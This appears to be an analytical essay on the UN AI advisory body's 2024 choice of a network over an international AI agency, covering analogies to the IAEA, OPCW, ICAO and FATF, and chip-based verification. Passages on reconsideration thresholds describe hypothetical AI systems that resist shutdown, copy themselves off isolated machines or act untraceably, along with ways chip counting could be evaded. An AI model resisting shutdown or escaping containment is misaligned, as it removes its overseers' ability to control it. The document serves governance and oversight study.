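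The claim may still be true, because the members would probably have noticed if dozens of governments had been asking for an agency. They briefed governments in January, March and April 2024 and met Latin American and Caribbean states in May, and some members held government posts.

Without a count, though, a reader can't tell whether most governments opposed an agency, a few powerful ones did, or most had no opinion. It is quite possible that most had no opinion, since most countries had not joined any of the main AI initiatives outside the UN. There would have been little point in pressing governments that had studied a design and rejected it, but if most had never seen one, the obvious next step would have been to draw one up and ask them.

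The members recommended a panel and a fund despite objections on record from the United States. They were evidently willing to go beyond what the most important country in AI wanted when they thought a proposal was good enough, so a lack of government support for an agency cannot by itself explain why they did not recommend one.

The claim that an agency would be expensive also needs support. The report's discussion of a possible agency doesn't estimate the cost, so governments can hardly judge whether it would be too expensive. The report did put a figure on the spending needed for AI capacity when it proposed the global fund. The comparison is not entirely fair, because donors could choose what to give the fund and could contribute computing time instead of cash, while members of an international agency usually have to pay a yearly share.

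### What the members said about the decision

The members had shown some preference for a network before most of the consultations took place. One of the guiding principles in their interim report of December 2023 was that AI governance must be "universal, networked and rooted in adaptive multi-stakeholder collaboration". In March 2024, more than two weeks before the first deep dive, Philip Thigo, one of the members, spoke at a meeting of UN organisations. According to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-seventh session* (2024), he shared the view that AI governance would need to be "multilayered and networked".

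Thigo also told the meeting that the members were particularly interested in how to pay for data, computing power and talent at a time when many governments were short of funds. Governments that struggle to pay for computers are unlikely to be keen to pay for an agency's inspectors, though Thigo was not discussing an agency.

Carme Artigas, one of the two co-chairs, seems to have been firmer than the final report, which said only that the members did not "currently" recommend an agency. She spoke at a *Fortune* conference in New York in November 2024, and Burleigh (2024), in *This United Nations AI official explains why she doesn’t want an international agency for AI*, reported that the UN was not keen on creating an agency to regulate the technology. If the headline represents Artigas fairly, she opposed an agency and was not just waiting for better evidence. Burleigh set the UN's position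 against the speed at which AI was developing. That speed is a fair objection to a slow treaty organisation, but also a reason to start negotiating sooner.

Ian Bremmer, one of the two rapporteurs, founded GZERO Media, which published *The UN unveils plan for AI*. The article disclosed his role and went through all seven of the final report's recommendations, but did not mention an international AI agency, which the advisory body's members had considered.

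The final report is "a majority consensus", according to a note at the front, and no member had to endorse every point. The members affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning that it was not unanimous. This is normal for a long document with 39 signatories, but it means outsiders can't tell how the members divided on an agency. They may have been nearly unanimous or almost evenly split, or they may never have voted.

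The members could easily have disagreed about an agency. They included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded research on catastrophic risks from AI, and senior staff from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, companies an agency might have inspected. All members served in a personal capacity, and I know of no evidence that anyone acted for an employer. The word "currently" could be a compromise between members who wanted an agency and those who did not, but that is a guess.

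### The UN system's white paper

The members also had advice from inside the UN. More than 40 UN bodies contributed to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024), a survey of the UN's existing institutions and rules that might apply to AI. The white paper concluded that no single model would suit every function, and that the UN system would benefit from continuing a "networked approach".

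The report gave two reasons for caution about copying the agencies that oversee nuclear energy, aviation and shipping. First, governments spent decades agreeing on what makes a plane or a reactor safe, but they still had different ideas about safety thresholds for AI, while companies were releasing new models at record rates. Second, AI systems would be harder to inspect because they are more spread out than aeroplanes, ships or nuclear material, and some are open-source, so anyone can download and change them. Thousands of people may have modified an open-source model within a week of its approval, whereas an inspector can expect an approved plane to be the same a week later.

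These are better arguments than a lack of appetite, because they concern the work an agency would do. But the white paper still recommended considering audits, inspections and certification for AI. It suggested that existing agencies could offer useful lessons about how many staff an auditor needs, what should be on the checklist, and what happens after a failed audit. It left the UN's role in existential risk, the risk OpenAI had wanted an international authority to concentrate on, to "further deliberations".

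The white paper is not independent evidence for the members' conclusion. It was written by people from organisations that would keep their roles under a network and might lose some to a new agency. They had also shared their preliminary findings with the members in December 2023, and the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination recorded that officials at the March meeting found the draft well aligned with the interim report. Seeing each other's drafts made the two groups more likely to agree, whether or not they were right.

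### The best argument against a central body

A good argument against creating a new agency in 2024 should hold even if every government had wanted one. I think the most persuasive is that governments would have had to settle the rules too early.

If governments had started negotiating a treaty in September 2024, they would have had to decide which AI systems it covered, what developers had to declare, and what counted as passing a safety test. There was no agreement on any of this, and the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination noted that adopting an international standard can take several years. The negotiators might have covered every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. If developers then learned to build equally dangerous models with less, inspections would miss those models. Changing the threshold would need the consent of governments, including any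 that benefited from the old one.

A treaty that the United States, China and a hundred other countries would all have signed in 2024 would probably have contained weak obligations, and some of the countries that mattered most would probably have refused to sign a stricter one. A weak agency could be worse than none if governments used its approval as proof that they had dealt with the problem. The Carnegie Endowment's working paper was similarly pessimistic about AI treaties.

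Mistakes are easier to correct in a network than in an agency. The members suggested setting up the scientific panel for an initial three to five years, after which the Secretary-General would review it. Governments very rarely close a treaty organisation, but the UN could let the panel lapse if it proved useless.

A treaty doesn't have to contain every technical detail. ICAO's Council, for example, can adopt new aviation standards by a two-thirds vote, and a country that cannot comply notifies the organisation of the difference. An AI agency could update its thresholds in the same way. That would keep its rules reasonably up to date, but it wouldn't solve the problem of weak obligations, because governments that distrust one another may not give a council that much power. So there was a respectable case for waiting in 2024, and it was stronger than the one the report gave.

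The report also gave political reasons, including governments' reluctance to create an agency. That reluctance was good evidence of what governments would sign that year, but it was no evidence about whether an agency would make anyone safer. Guterres had appointed the advisory body's members to advise governments, and advice is most useful when it covers something governments have not already decided to do. If the members thought an agency might be necessary, governments' reluctance was a reason to make the full case for one.

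The members would probably reply that if they had asked for inspectors and the major powers had refused, governments might have dismissed the scientific panel and the dialogue along with the agency. That risk was serious and may well have been worth avoiding. But they could have taken the smaller risk of publishing a design for an agency, with a budget, a list of what its inspectors would check and a plan for how governments would vote, and left the decision for later. They did suggest that the scientific panel might commission research on the question, which left the work to a body that governments had not yet created.

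## What the report took from nuclear, weapons, aviation and finance bodies

Near the end of its final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI compared AI with nuclear energy, chemical and biological weapons, aviation, shipping, finance and particle physics. It added a two-page box of lessons that anyone designing an AI agency later could use. The members thought an agency would need a tailored design that borrowed from several of these arrangements rather than copying any one of them whole.

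The institutions they chose have very different ways of getting countries to comply.

| Body or treaty | How it secures compliance | What the members thought AI could borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declarations and inspections | Limits on access, rules for storage and use, a ban on weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention | A ban with no verification system | Regular scientific review |
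| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Audits and access to markets | Shared safety standards that national regulators apply |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Peer review and damage to reputation | Standards that work without a treaty |
| Financial Stability Board (FSB) | Warnings to officials who have their own powers | Early warning of severe risks |
| CERN | Little to enforce, because members pay for a shared laboratory | Pooled money, talent and equipment |
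| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspections, backed by the threat of Security Council action | Peaceful benefits in exchange for checks |

### Chemical and biological weapons

The members used the history of chemical weapons agreements to show that weak rules can become strong ones. Governments agreed the first limits in the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, added the Geneva Protocol in 1925, and concluded the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993. The early agreements had no inspectors, but the 1993 convention created an organisation that sends inspectors to military sites and ordinary chemical plants. This set a precedent for international inspections in a large civilian industry.

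States took 94 years to agree to the convention, and verification was one of the reasons. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) write in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that states did not agree until they had worked out how to verify compliance, which took decades. This counts against the objection from the consultations that treaty obligations must come first.

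The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has never had a verification protocol, and Harack and colleagues give two reasons for this. The great powers thought it unlikely that secret violations would seriously threaten their security. Offensive and defensive research are also so similar that inspectors would have to collect information on the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including trade secrets. The UN advisory body's members listed the convention among the institutions an AI agency could learn from. They mentioned its provision for scientific review, but not that it has no system for checking compliance.

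AI has the same problem with trade secrets, but governments may not be able to settle for an unverified ban. If they come to see advanced AI as decisive for their security, they are unlikely to give it up just because a rival promises to do the same. Harack and colleagues therefore expect that any major agreement may need robust verification.

The members also drew on limits on research. In 1975, biologists agreed on precautions for experiments that move genes between organisms. The rules required stricter containment for experiments with a higher estimated risk, and essentially prohibited some that nobody could be sure of containing. For AI, a similar rule might require developers to test a model on isolated computers before connecting it to anything else, and forbid them to build a system they had no way to contain. The members thought AI research might one day need a "red line" like the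 restrictions on human cloning. Biologists did not need an international inspectorate to adopt the 1975 limits, but unlike AI researchers, they agreed fairly well on which experiments were dangerous.

### Aviation and finance

ICAO's standards work because countries can refuse to let a plane land. The members liked this penalty for non-compliance but called the comparison with AI imperfect. Aircraft are a well-established technology, and civilian airliners are easy to tell from fighter jets, whereas the same general-purpose AI model can draft a hospital's letters and help an army plan an attack.

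Refusing market access would also be harder for AI than for aviation, because a plane has to land at an airport, whereas a person can use an AI model on a server in another country. A government could stop a company from selling its model to local banks and hospitals. Such a ban would matter a great deal if the European Union imposed it, but smaller countries such as Malta would have to act together to have much effect.

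The FATF, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, has no treaty. It publishes recommendations, and officials from other countries review whether a government has followed them. It also lists countries with weak controls. Foreign banks treat customers from those countries more cautiously, so being listed soon costs money. The members praised the FATF for extending its work to the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes without starting again.

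An AI version of the FATF could check whether a government makes developers test their models and whether its regulator employs anyone who understands the results. It would not need a large inspectorate or a new treaty, which answers two of the objections to an agency. Its weakness is that it would lack the leverage the FATF's founders had from controlling banks that everybody else needed. The United States and China have the most advanced AI, and it is hard to see which foreign companies would shun them after a bad review.

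The G20 countries created the Financial Stability Board in 2009 to watch for risks to the whole financial system. It brings together finance officials and international organisations, and the members thought this made it quick and flexible. It also has good information, because many of its officials can demand figures from banks at home. An AI equivalent would depend on national regulators having similar powers over developers. President Biden's 2023 executive order required American companies to notify the government of very large training runs and share safety test results, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

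The members concluded from the examples of the FSB and the IAEA that there "may be a similar need to create a new AI-focused institution" to monitor severe risks as these became clearer. Such an institution would be closer to an agency than the small office they recommended. It would monitor and warn, but governments would decide whether to intervene.

### CERN and shared research

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has little need to secure compliance. Its member countries jointly pay for machines for their scientists that few of them could afford alone. The UN advisory body thought CERN was a better comparison for sharing AI than an early plan to pool nuclear fuel for peaceful purposes, which "did not work out as planned". But it thought AI needed a more distributed approach than experimental physics.

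A joint laboratory is probably the easiest arrangement in the table to verify. Harack and colleagues judged that governments could already verify agreements to pool AI resources, because a shared institution usually gives its members enough information to see that nobody is misusing what they put in. They cite the European Coal and Steel Community, which dealt with industries central to its members' security. But members would learn nothing from the laboratory about what each of them is doing at home, so a government could pay its share and also run a secret project.

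The members said the CERN model could also be useful if governments wanted enforceable red lines for AI. Governments could promise to pool resources "as part of the bargain", so that countries that gave up some freedom to develop AI would get something in return, as they do under the IAEA.

### The limits of the nuclear comparison

The members admired the IAEA's bargain of peaceful benefits in exchange for checks, and wrote that the nuclear regime shows that good norms are "necessary but not sufficient for effective regulation". They then gave four reasons why AI is different:

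- Nuclear energy involves well-defined processes and specific materials, while "AI" is a vague term for a technology with an extremely wide range of uses.
- Those materials are unevenly distributed around the world.
- States control much of the material and infrastructure, whereas the most powerful AI is in the hands of both companies and states.
- Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and the members expected AI weapons to be neither.

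These are common objections. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits. Besides the members' points, critics mention the speed of AI development and the IAEA's trouble with enforcement. They also argue that there is no agreement about AI's dangers comparable to the reaction to the bombing of Hiroshima.

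Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can still be useful where the two differ, because we can also learn from failures. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear raw materials and had a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent and rejected it. A country that leads in AI should expect the same response if it proposes an agency that would keep every country in its current position.

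*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes further, examining the IAEA's verification mechanisms one by one for methods AI inspectors could borrow.

### The reply that chips resemble nuclear material

The main reply to the members' objections is that inspectors could focus on the chips developers use to train the largest models. Researchers were already making this argument, but the members did not discuss it in their paragraph on the limits of the nuclear comparison. Hatz describes a 2023 study in which Mauricio Baker argued that verification for AI might become no harder than problems governments had already solved for nuclear weapons, if they focused on hardware and started developing the methods early.

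In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain why chips are the best thing to count. They wanted a resource that has few other uses and takes up a lot of space. Data and algorithms take up almost no space. Electricity is easier to notice, but factories and homes use it too. Advanced AI chips meet both criteria fairly well, because companies use them mainly for large-scale AI and need thousands of them in big data centres.

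Many steps in making AI chips depend on fewer companies than the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, found one to three companies at many steps of the chip supply chain, compared with between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the nuclear goods.

Private ownership of data centres does not rule out international inspection. The IAEA already inspects privately owned nuclear plants, because their governments have agreed to let it in. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites the example of American meat producers, which may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. Data centres hold more valuable secrets than slaughterhouses, but the principle that inspectors can work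 permanently inside a private business is well established.

Training the largest models is expensive and hard to hide. Belfield expected the biggest training run possible by 2030 to need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much power as a city of a million people uses. He said his argument would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient methods, or became good at training one model across many sites.

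Hatz also records weaknesses in this reply. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. It is also less clear which chips to count. Harack and colleagues warn that the most powerful gaming processors are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

### What an inspector could learn by counting chips

Suppose a treaty applies to every model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Biden's executive order used this threshold for reporting, and Belfield describes it as an emerging standard, though the EU's AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10²⁵. An inspector visits a data centre and counts 25,000 chips. Each can sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly the training speed of an Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip in 2024.

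The calculation is short:

25,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁹ operations per second

10²⁶ operations ÷ 10¹⁹ operations per second = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

The inspector now knows that this data centre could reach the threshold in just under four months. A site with only 1,000 of these chips would take almost eight years, so on its own it would be a low priority. A site with 200,000 would take about two weeks, and is more realistic for a leading developer, since Baker and colleagues estimate that the most advanced models in early 2025 were trained on a scale near hundreds of thousands of chips.

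How often inspectors would have to check also depends on these times. Harack and colleagues point out that "breakout time", the time a country would need to make a nuclear weapon, affects how frequent nuclear checks must be. If a data centre can break the rule in two weeks, a yearly visit will not reveal the violation until long after the model is finished, so inspectors would need cameras or automatic records between visits.

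The chip count shows only what the chips could have done. To find out how they were used, inspectors need what *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls "compute accounting". The data centre logs its jobs, inspectors check the log, and the operator shows that those jobs left too little time for a forbidden training run.

In the example, 25,000 chips running for 116 days provide about 69 million chip-hours. If inspectors confirm that 40 million of these were used to answer customers' questions, the remaining 29 million would allow about 4.2 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the threshold. That would show the operator did not do the whole training run in that period.

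But after three such periods, the unexplained hours would add up to enough for almost 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, so inspectors would have to carry the balance forward from one period to the next. They would also have to combine the accounts of different sites. Five data centres with 5,000 chips each have the same total capacity as the one in the example, and Scher and Thiergart expect better distributed training to make them easier to use together.

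### How this differs from counting plutonium

The IAEA also uses a threshold called the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which nobody can rule out that a country could make a bomb. The threshold is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which needs more processing first.

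Inspectors start with the amount a plant had at the last check, add what has arrived, subtract what has left, and compare the result with what they measure. If a store should hold 110 kilograms of plutonium and they measure 109.5, half a kilogram is missing, which is well below a significant quantity.

Chips fit this method in some ways. Inspectors could give more weight to faster chips, as the IAEA does to more dangerous material, so 12,500 chips that are twice as fast would count the same as the 25,000 above. Chips are also easier to count than plutonium because they are separate objects and can carry serial numbers. Plutonium may be dissolved in a tank or stuck to the inside of a pipe.

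If all the plutonium is still in the store, nobody has made a bomb out of it. Training a model, however, does not use up the chips, so all 25,000 can still be in their racks on the day of the inspection even if the company used them last month to train a forbidden model. Counting is therefore most of an inspector's job with plutonium but only the start of it with chips.

The computing threshold also goes out of date faster than the plutonium threshold. Developers keep finding methods that need fewer operations to reach a given level of AI capability, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and engineering that change slowly. If the number of operations needed halved every year, two years later the same 25,000 chips could produce a model as capable as the original in 29 days, using a quarter of the operations in the treaty's threshold.

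Chip accounts are also a poor guide to what happens after training. A trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights. If a company publishes the file, thousands of people can copy it while all the original chips remain accounted for. Plutonium can't be copied this way, and Hatz notes that the risk has no direct nuclear parallel.

People can then fine-tune their copy, which means training it a little further for a particular purpose. If that takes a thousandth of the original operations, 100 of the same chips could do it in a month, and an inspector looking for sites with thousands of chips would not notice. The count also wouldn't show whether customers were using a model to design medicines or to write disinformation. Baker and colleagues limited their study to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, and admitted it is unclear whether advanced AI has to run on that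 scale to be dangerous.

The members were about half right. As they said, weaponising an existing model can be cheap and easy to hide. Counting chips does little to prevent that. But creating one of the most capable models is still a huge industrial project, and it requires specialised chips that few companies can make. An agency could plausibly oversee this stage, which is the one that matters most to people who fear losing control of advanced AI.

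A chip count may work better as a trigger for closer scrutiny than as a limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, recommends using a threshold this way. Above it, auditors would examine the model, the developer's information security and how the developer governs its work.

### What governments could verify now

Harack and colleagues gave the fullest assessment of which AI agreements governments could verify in 2025 and which after five years of serious effort. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

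| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detect AI emergencies from computations and respond | No | Maybe |
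| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The fourth row is the closest to an IAEA for AI. On this assessment, an agency that opened soon after the final report could not have reliably verified rules about what data centres were computing, even if every government had signed a treaty. That would have been a good technical reason to wait, but also a reason to fund research immediately.

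The last row is awkward for the members because the autonomous weapons treaty they supported would be among the hardest to verify. Governments might still want such a treaty, as they wanted the ban on biological weapons, but they would have to rely much more on norms and intelligence.

Scher and Thiergart wrote that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to check that the chips stayed there. This would require governments' permission but no new technology. Scher and Thiergart also recommended tracking chips from the factory, which they considered more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

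Inspectors can also talk to people, since a large, secret training run needs researchers, engineers, suppliers and managers, any of whom might report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, and also suggest staff interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies. They are unsure how well any of these would work, which depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Still, a tip from outside can matter a great deal, as it did with Iran's secret nuclear work.

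### What still needs years of work

It is much harder to check what the chips are doing without exposing secrets. Companies want to protect their models and data, and governments may run military or intelligence work on the same machines. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a method suitable for road traffic statistics might be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. Fear of exposing secrets can also make inspections fail. Harack and colleagues recall that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared foreign powers would learn about his security apparatus and use that knowledge to attack him.

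Their solution, roughly, is for a data centre's equipment to produce a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, from the data and program used in a job while the job runs. The code does not reveal the data, but it prevents the operator from later claiming to have used different data or a different program. The operator then sends the actual data to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and inspected. Computers there check that the data match the code, run the agreed tests and release only the result. A government could learn that its rival had kept to the rule without seeing the rival's model.

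The codes can come from security features inside the AI chips or from separate devices attached to the network. Some leading chips already have such features, but Baker and colleagues warn that they are not secure enough against a determined government. Designing new chips and replacing those already in use would take several years. Each country would also have to confirm that the manufacturer had not hidden anything in the new chips, which is nearly impossible to do once a chip is finished.

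External devices may be quicker. Harack and colleagues thought that focused work might produce and install some in as little as several months, but said the difficulty, cost and time of doing this at scale were uncertain. Scher and Thiergart estimated that developers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues were more cautious. They could outline a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but many of the devices did not exist yet or had not been seriously tested.

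One way to check a declared computing job is to rerun part of it and see whether it gives the same answer. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same figures in a different order can give a slightly different result. Baker and colleagues identified six such obstacles to repeating a model's answers exactly and found a fairly simple remedy for each. They also estimated that storing the necessary records would add only about 0.01 per cent to the cost of running a large model. Building a data centre that rival governments both trust to do the rerunning is much harder.

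The three reports agree that verification of rules for data centres is achievable but mostly not ready. Their agreement is useful evidence, but the reports are not fully independent, because Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage co-wrote the Oxford report and each contributed to one of the other two. All three also assume that governments want verification to work, which was far from certain in 2024.

Hardware would solve only part of the problem. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* describes a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board that defines AI verification as independently confirming how a system was trained, what it can do and whether its developer tested it properly. Commitments and chip accounts mainly help with the training, so an inspector might be able to prove exactly which model a company had trained and still not know whether it was dangerous. To judge what a model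 can do, inspectors need good tests, and Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the science of such tests was still at an early stage. Jack Clark had told the Security Council much the same in July 2023.

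## The conditions the report set for reconsidering

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI left open the possibility of a stronger institution. It wrote that if the risks of AI became "more serious, and more concentrated", governments might have to consider one with powers to monitor, require reports, verify and enforce. The wording is doubly cautious, because worse risks only "might" require action, and that action is only to "consider" such an institution.

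"More serious" means that AI hurts more people, costs more money or causes trouble in more countries. "More concentrated" is less clear, and the members did not define it. Elsewhere they mostly wrote about the concentration of wealth and power in a few companies and countries, but here they probably meant danger from a small number of very powerful systems. This reading fits the idea of an agency, because inspectors could watch a dozen large projects but not millions of users. It also fits a footnote in which the members observed that any given AI system gets cheaper over time, while the most advanced ones, "arguably the most important to control", get more expensive.

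But if a company published a model that could help people make a dangerous virus, and thousands of people downloaded it, the risk would become more serious and less concentrated. The condition, read literally, would not be met, although most governments would want to do something.

The members were also inconsistent about whether greater risks would change their assessment. They wrote in the main text that if risks became more acute and the stakes rose, "such calculations will change", but the executive summary has almost the same sentence with "may" in place of "will". This could be an editing slip, but it lets governments on either side of the question quote the version that suits them. The members did not say in either version that the answer would be an agency. In their box of lessons from older institutions, they suggested that the scientific panel itself "could be evolved to match emerging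 needs".

### Three possible thresholds

The members then gave three examples of developments that could justify starting a formal process:

- the prospect of somebody developing AI systems that people cannot control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", which the members did not think existed in 2024.

A system is uncontrollable if people cannot reliably stop it or change what it is doing, and uncontainable if they cannot keep it on the computers it is meant to run on. A developer could test for both by putting a system on isolated machines, giving it a long task and ordering it to stop halfway through. If it carried on, or copied itself to a machine outside, that would be some evidence of a problem. One failure wouldn't be conclusive, since engineers might fix the fault or cut the power. It would be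 more worrying if systems from several companies kept failing after repeated repairs, or if an operator could not shut one down outside a laboratory.

However, the members wrote about the "prospect" of such systems, which is much easier to satisfy. They also wrote in the report that no one understands AI's inner workings well enough "to fully control its outputs or predict its evolution". Read literally, the condition was arguably already met when the report came out. The members can't have meant that, or they would have recommended starting the process. Perhaps they had in mind a developer with firm plans for a system it had no proven way to contain, but they did not explain when a general worry becomes a prospect.

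An untraceable system could arise if someone downloaded an open model, changed it and set it to work as an agent, a program that carries out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. Running on servers rented with a stolen credit card, the agent might break into hospital computers in four countries. The police might find the servers but not the person who rented them. Governments would want a report from investigators who had followed the payments, the server records and the origins of the model without finding anyone.

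Whether anyone can trace a system depends partly on who is looking. A small country's police might give up on a case that American intelligence could solve in a week. Criminals also hid behind stolen accounts long before they had AI, so governments would have to decide what AI had changed. An agency that inspected declared data centres would be little help here, because nobody would have declared the program. Investigators with a right to records from several countries would be more useful.

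The members put "superintelligence" in quotation marks and did not define it. Researchers could look for a system that outperforms leading experts in most fields, or one that makes large advances in AI research with little human help. People would argue about the results, because a system might solve problems that no mathematician can solve and still fail to run a small shop for a month. The members asked only for qualities that "suggest the emergence" of superintelligence, so governments would not need proof. But the developer would see the signs first, perhaps months before releasing the system, and might have commercial reasons to hide or exaggerate them.

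### The watching brief

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed a "watching brief" to find out whether any of this was happening, in which distinguished experts would follow the technology and warn of changes. The scientific panel could commission research on the question, and governments could share incidents at the policy dialogue. Member States would decide whether to begin a formal process.

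Suppose researchers in Toronto and Beijing find that several models resist attempts to switch them off. The panel commissions a study and publishes the results. At the next meeting of the policy dialogue, two governments describe incidents involving the same models. A group of countries then drafts a General Assembly resolution to open negotiations, and the Assembly votes on it. This could work, but someone has to choose to take each step.

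The drafting was also inconsistent. The members suggested that the panel commission this research for its quarterly digests, but under their first recommendation, those digests cover ways AI could help meet the UN's development goals, such as better health and education. Research on uncontrollable systems would fit better in the panel's extra reports on new risks. A government that disliked the subject could argue that it was outside the digests' remit.

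The rules for sharing incidents are a bigger weakness. The members wanted governments to voluntarily share significant incidents that had "stretched or exceeded" the capacity of state agencies. If a system broke out of a test and the company's engineers caught it within an hour, the incident would not have stretched any state agency, so nobody would be expected to report it. Yet near misses like this may be the best early evidence that systems are becoming harder to contain.

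Voluntary sharing has failed before. The Biological Weapons Convention relies on it, and Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme.

The members compared the policy dialogue's role to the World Health Organization's disease surveillance, which is much stricter. Governments must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international health emergency, and its Director-General can declare one. The policy dialogue would have no such deadline, and nobody would have the authority to declare an AI emergency.

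### What a future agency would do

The members listed six functions that an agency might have:

1. Developing and spreading standards and norms for AI safety.
2. Monitoring AI systems that could threaten international peace and security, or cause grave breaches of human rights or the laws of war.
3. Receiving and investigating reports of incidents or misuse, and reporting serious breaches.
4. Verifying compliance with international obligations.
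5. Coordinating accountability, emergency responses and remedies for harm after safety incidents.
6. Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses of AI.

The list does not include enforcement, one of the four powers the members had in mind for a stronger institution. The closest item is coordinating accountability. In practice, then, this agency would look much like the IAEA. Its monitoring would be fairly narrow, since systems such as a bank's customer-service chatbot do not threaten international peace.

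It seems odd to postpone investigating incidents. Investigators could establish whether a system had escaped its operators' control and whether anyone could trace it. Governments would need to know both to judge two of the three conditions. Without investigators, they would have to rely on press reports, their own intelligence services and whatever companies chose to publish.

The members also gave a reason for an agency that does not depend on the risks getting worse. They thought a global mechanism "might become essential" to formalise red lines if AI rules had to be enforceable. They wrote more firmly in a footnote that red lines would be enforceable only with worldwide support and monitoring of compliance. If governments agreed to ban some kind of AI, they would need someone to check compliance even if AI had not become more dangerous.

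The policy dialogue might debate the ban on uncontrollable systems. The members also mentioned a rule requiring AI to be transparent enough for people to trace its consequences to someone legally responsible. Each rule restates one of the report's thresholds for reconsidering an agency, so an uncontrollable system could both break the ban and be the reason to start work on a body to enforce it.

*Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a public appeal, urges governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable" red lines before the chance to intervene has passed. Inspectors could not verify a ban on "uncontrollable" AI without an agreed test of control.

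### No measurements and no duty to act

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI set no measurable threshold for its conditions, such as a test score, a number of incidents or an amount of computing power, and named no one to decide whether a condition had been met. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, have a threshold of 8 kilograms for plutonium, a board that votes on whether a state has complied, and a rule about where the board's report goes next. Even if everyone agreed that one of the AI conditions had been met, no government would have to do anything. When the incidents of 2026 revived the question of an agency, there was no agreed way to settle it.

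*International Agreements on AI Safety* is more concrete, since its audits would begin at a set amount of computing power. The advisory body (HLAB-AI) had included a timetable in its interim report but dropped it from the final one. GPD regretted this change in *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), published eleven days after the final report. In GPD's view, the interim report was meant to set a roadmap for when and how to put each function in place, while the final report concentrated on filling gaps between existing initiatives. It is harder to show that governments have missed a condition with no measure or date than to show that they have missed a deadline.

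Some vagueness in the conditions was sensible. A numerical threshold set in 2024 might soon have been out of date, and developers could have stayed just below it. The advisory body also could not oblige governments to do anything.

But a trigger does not have to create an agency. The members could have proposed, for example, that if most of the scientific panel judged a condition to be met, the General Assembly would hold a debate within 60 days. Governments could still have decided not to act, but they would have had to make that decision in public. The Secretary-General can already bring threats to international peace to the Security Council under Article 99 of the UN Charter. This power is useful, but it depends on one person's judgment, and five countries have a veto in the Council.

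### The danger of acting too late

The members made the best argument against their own approach when they warned that, because AI systems are fast, autonomous and opaque, waiting for a threat to emerge may mean that "any response will come too late". A fast system can do damage before diplomats can meet, and an autonomous one may keep going after its owner wants it to stop. Opacity is the biggest problem for monitoring, because experts may watch a system closely and still not notice that it has become dangerous.

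The members' historical examples don't help much either. The members pointed out that the world wars led to the modern international system and that ever more powerful weapons led to regimes limiting their spread. These examples show that governments can build strong institutions, but mostly after a disaster. This is a reasonable model for AI only if the world can recover from the first one.

An agency will open in time only if the warning comes before the harm by at least the time it takes to build the agency. The table shows how long it took to build the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which Wasil and colleagues note was modelled on the IAEA. The last column shows when an AI agency would open if it took as long to build and governments had started when the final report came out.

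| Basis for the estimate | Start | Opening | Time taken | An AI agency begun in September 2024 would open in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | President Eisenhower's proposal to the UN, December 1953 | July 1957 | 3 years 8 months | May 2028 |
| OPCW | Working group in Geneva, 1980 | April 1997 | About 17 years | 2041 |
| The members' 2023 estimate for verification | – | – | 3 years | September 2027 |

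Even these times are flattering, because the Baruch Plan dates from 1946 and the IAEA's first safeguards agreement from 1959.

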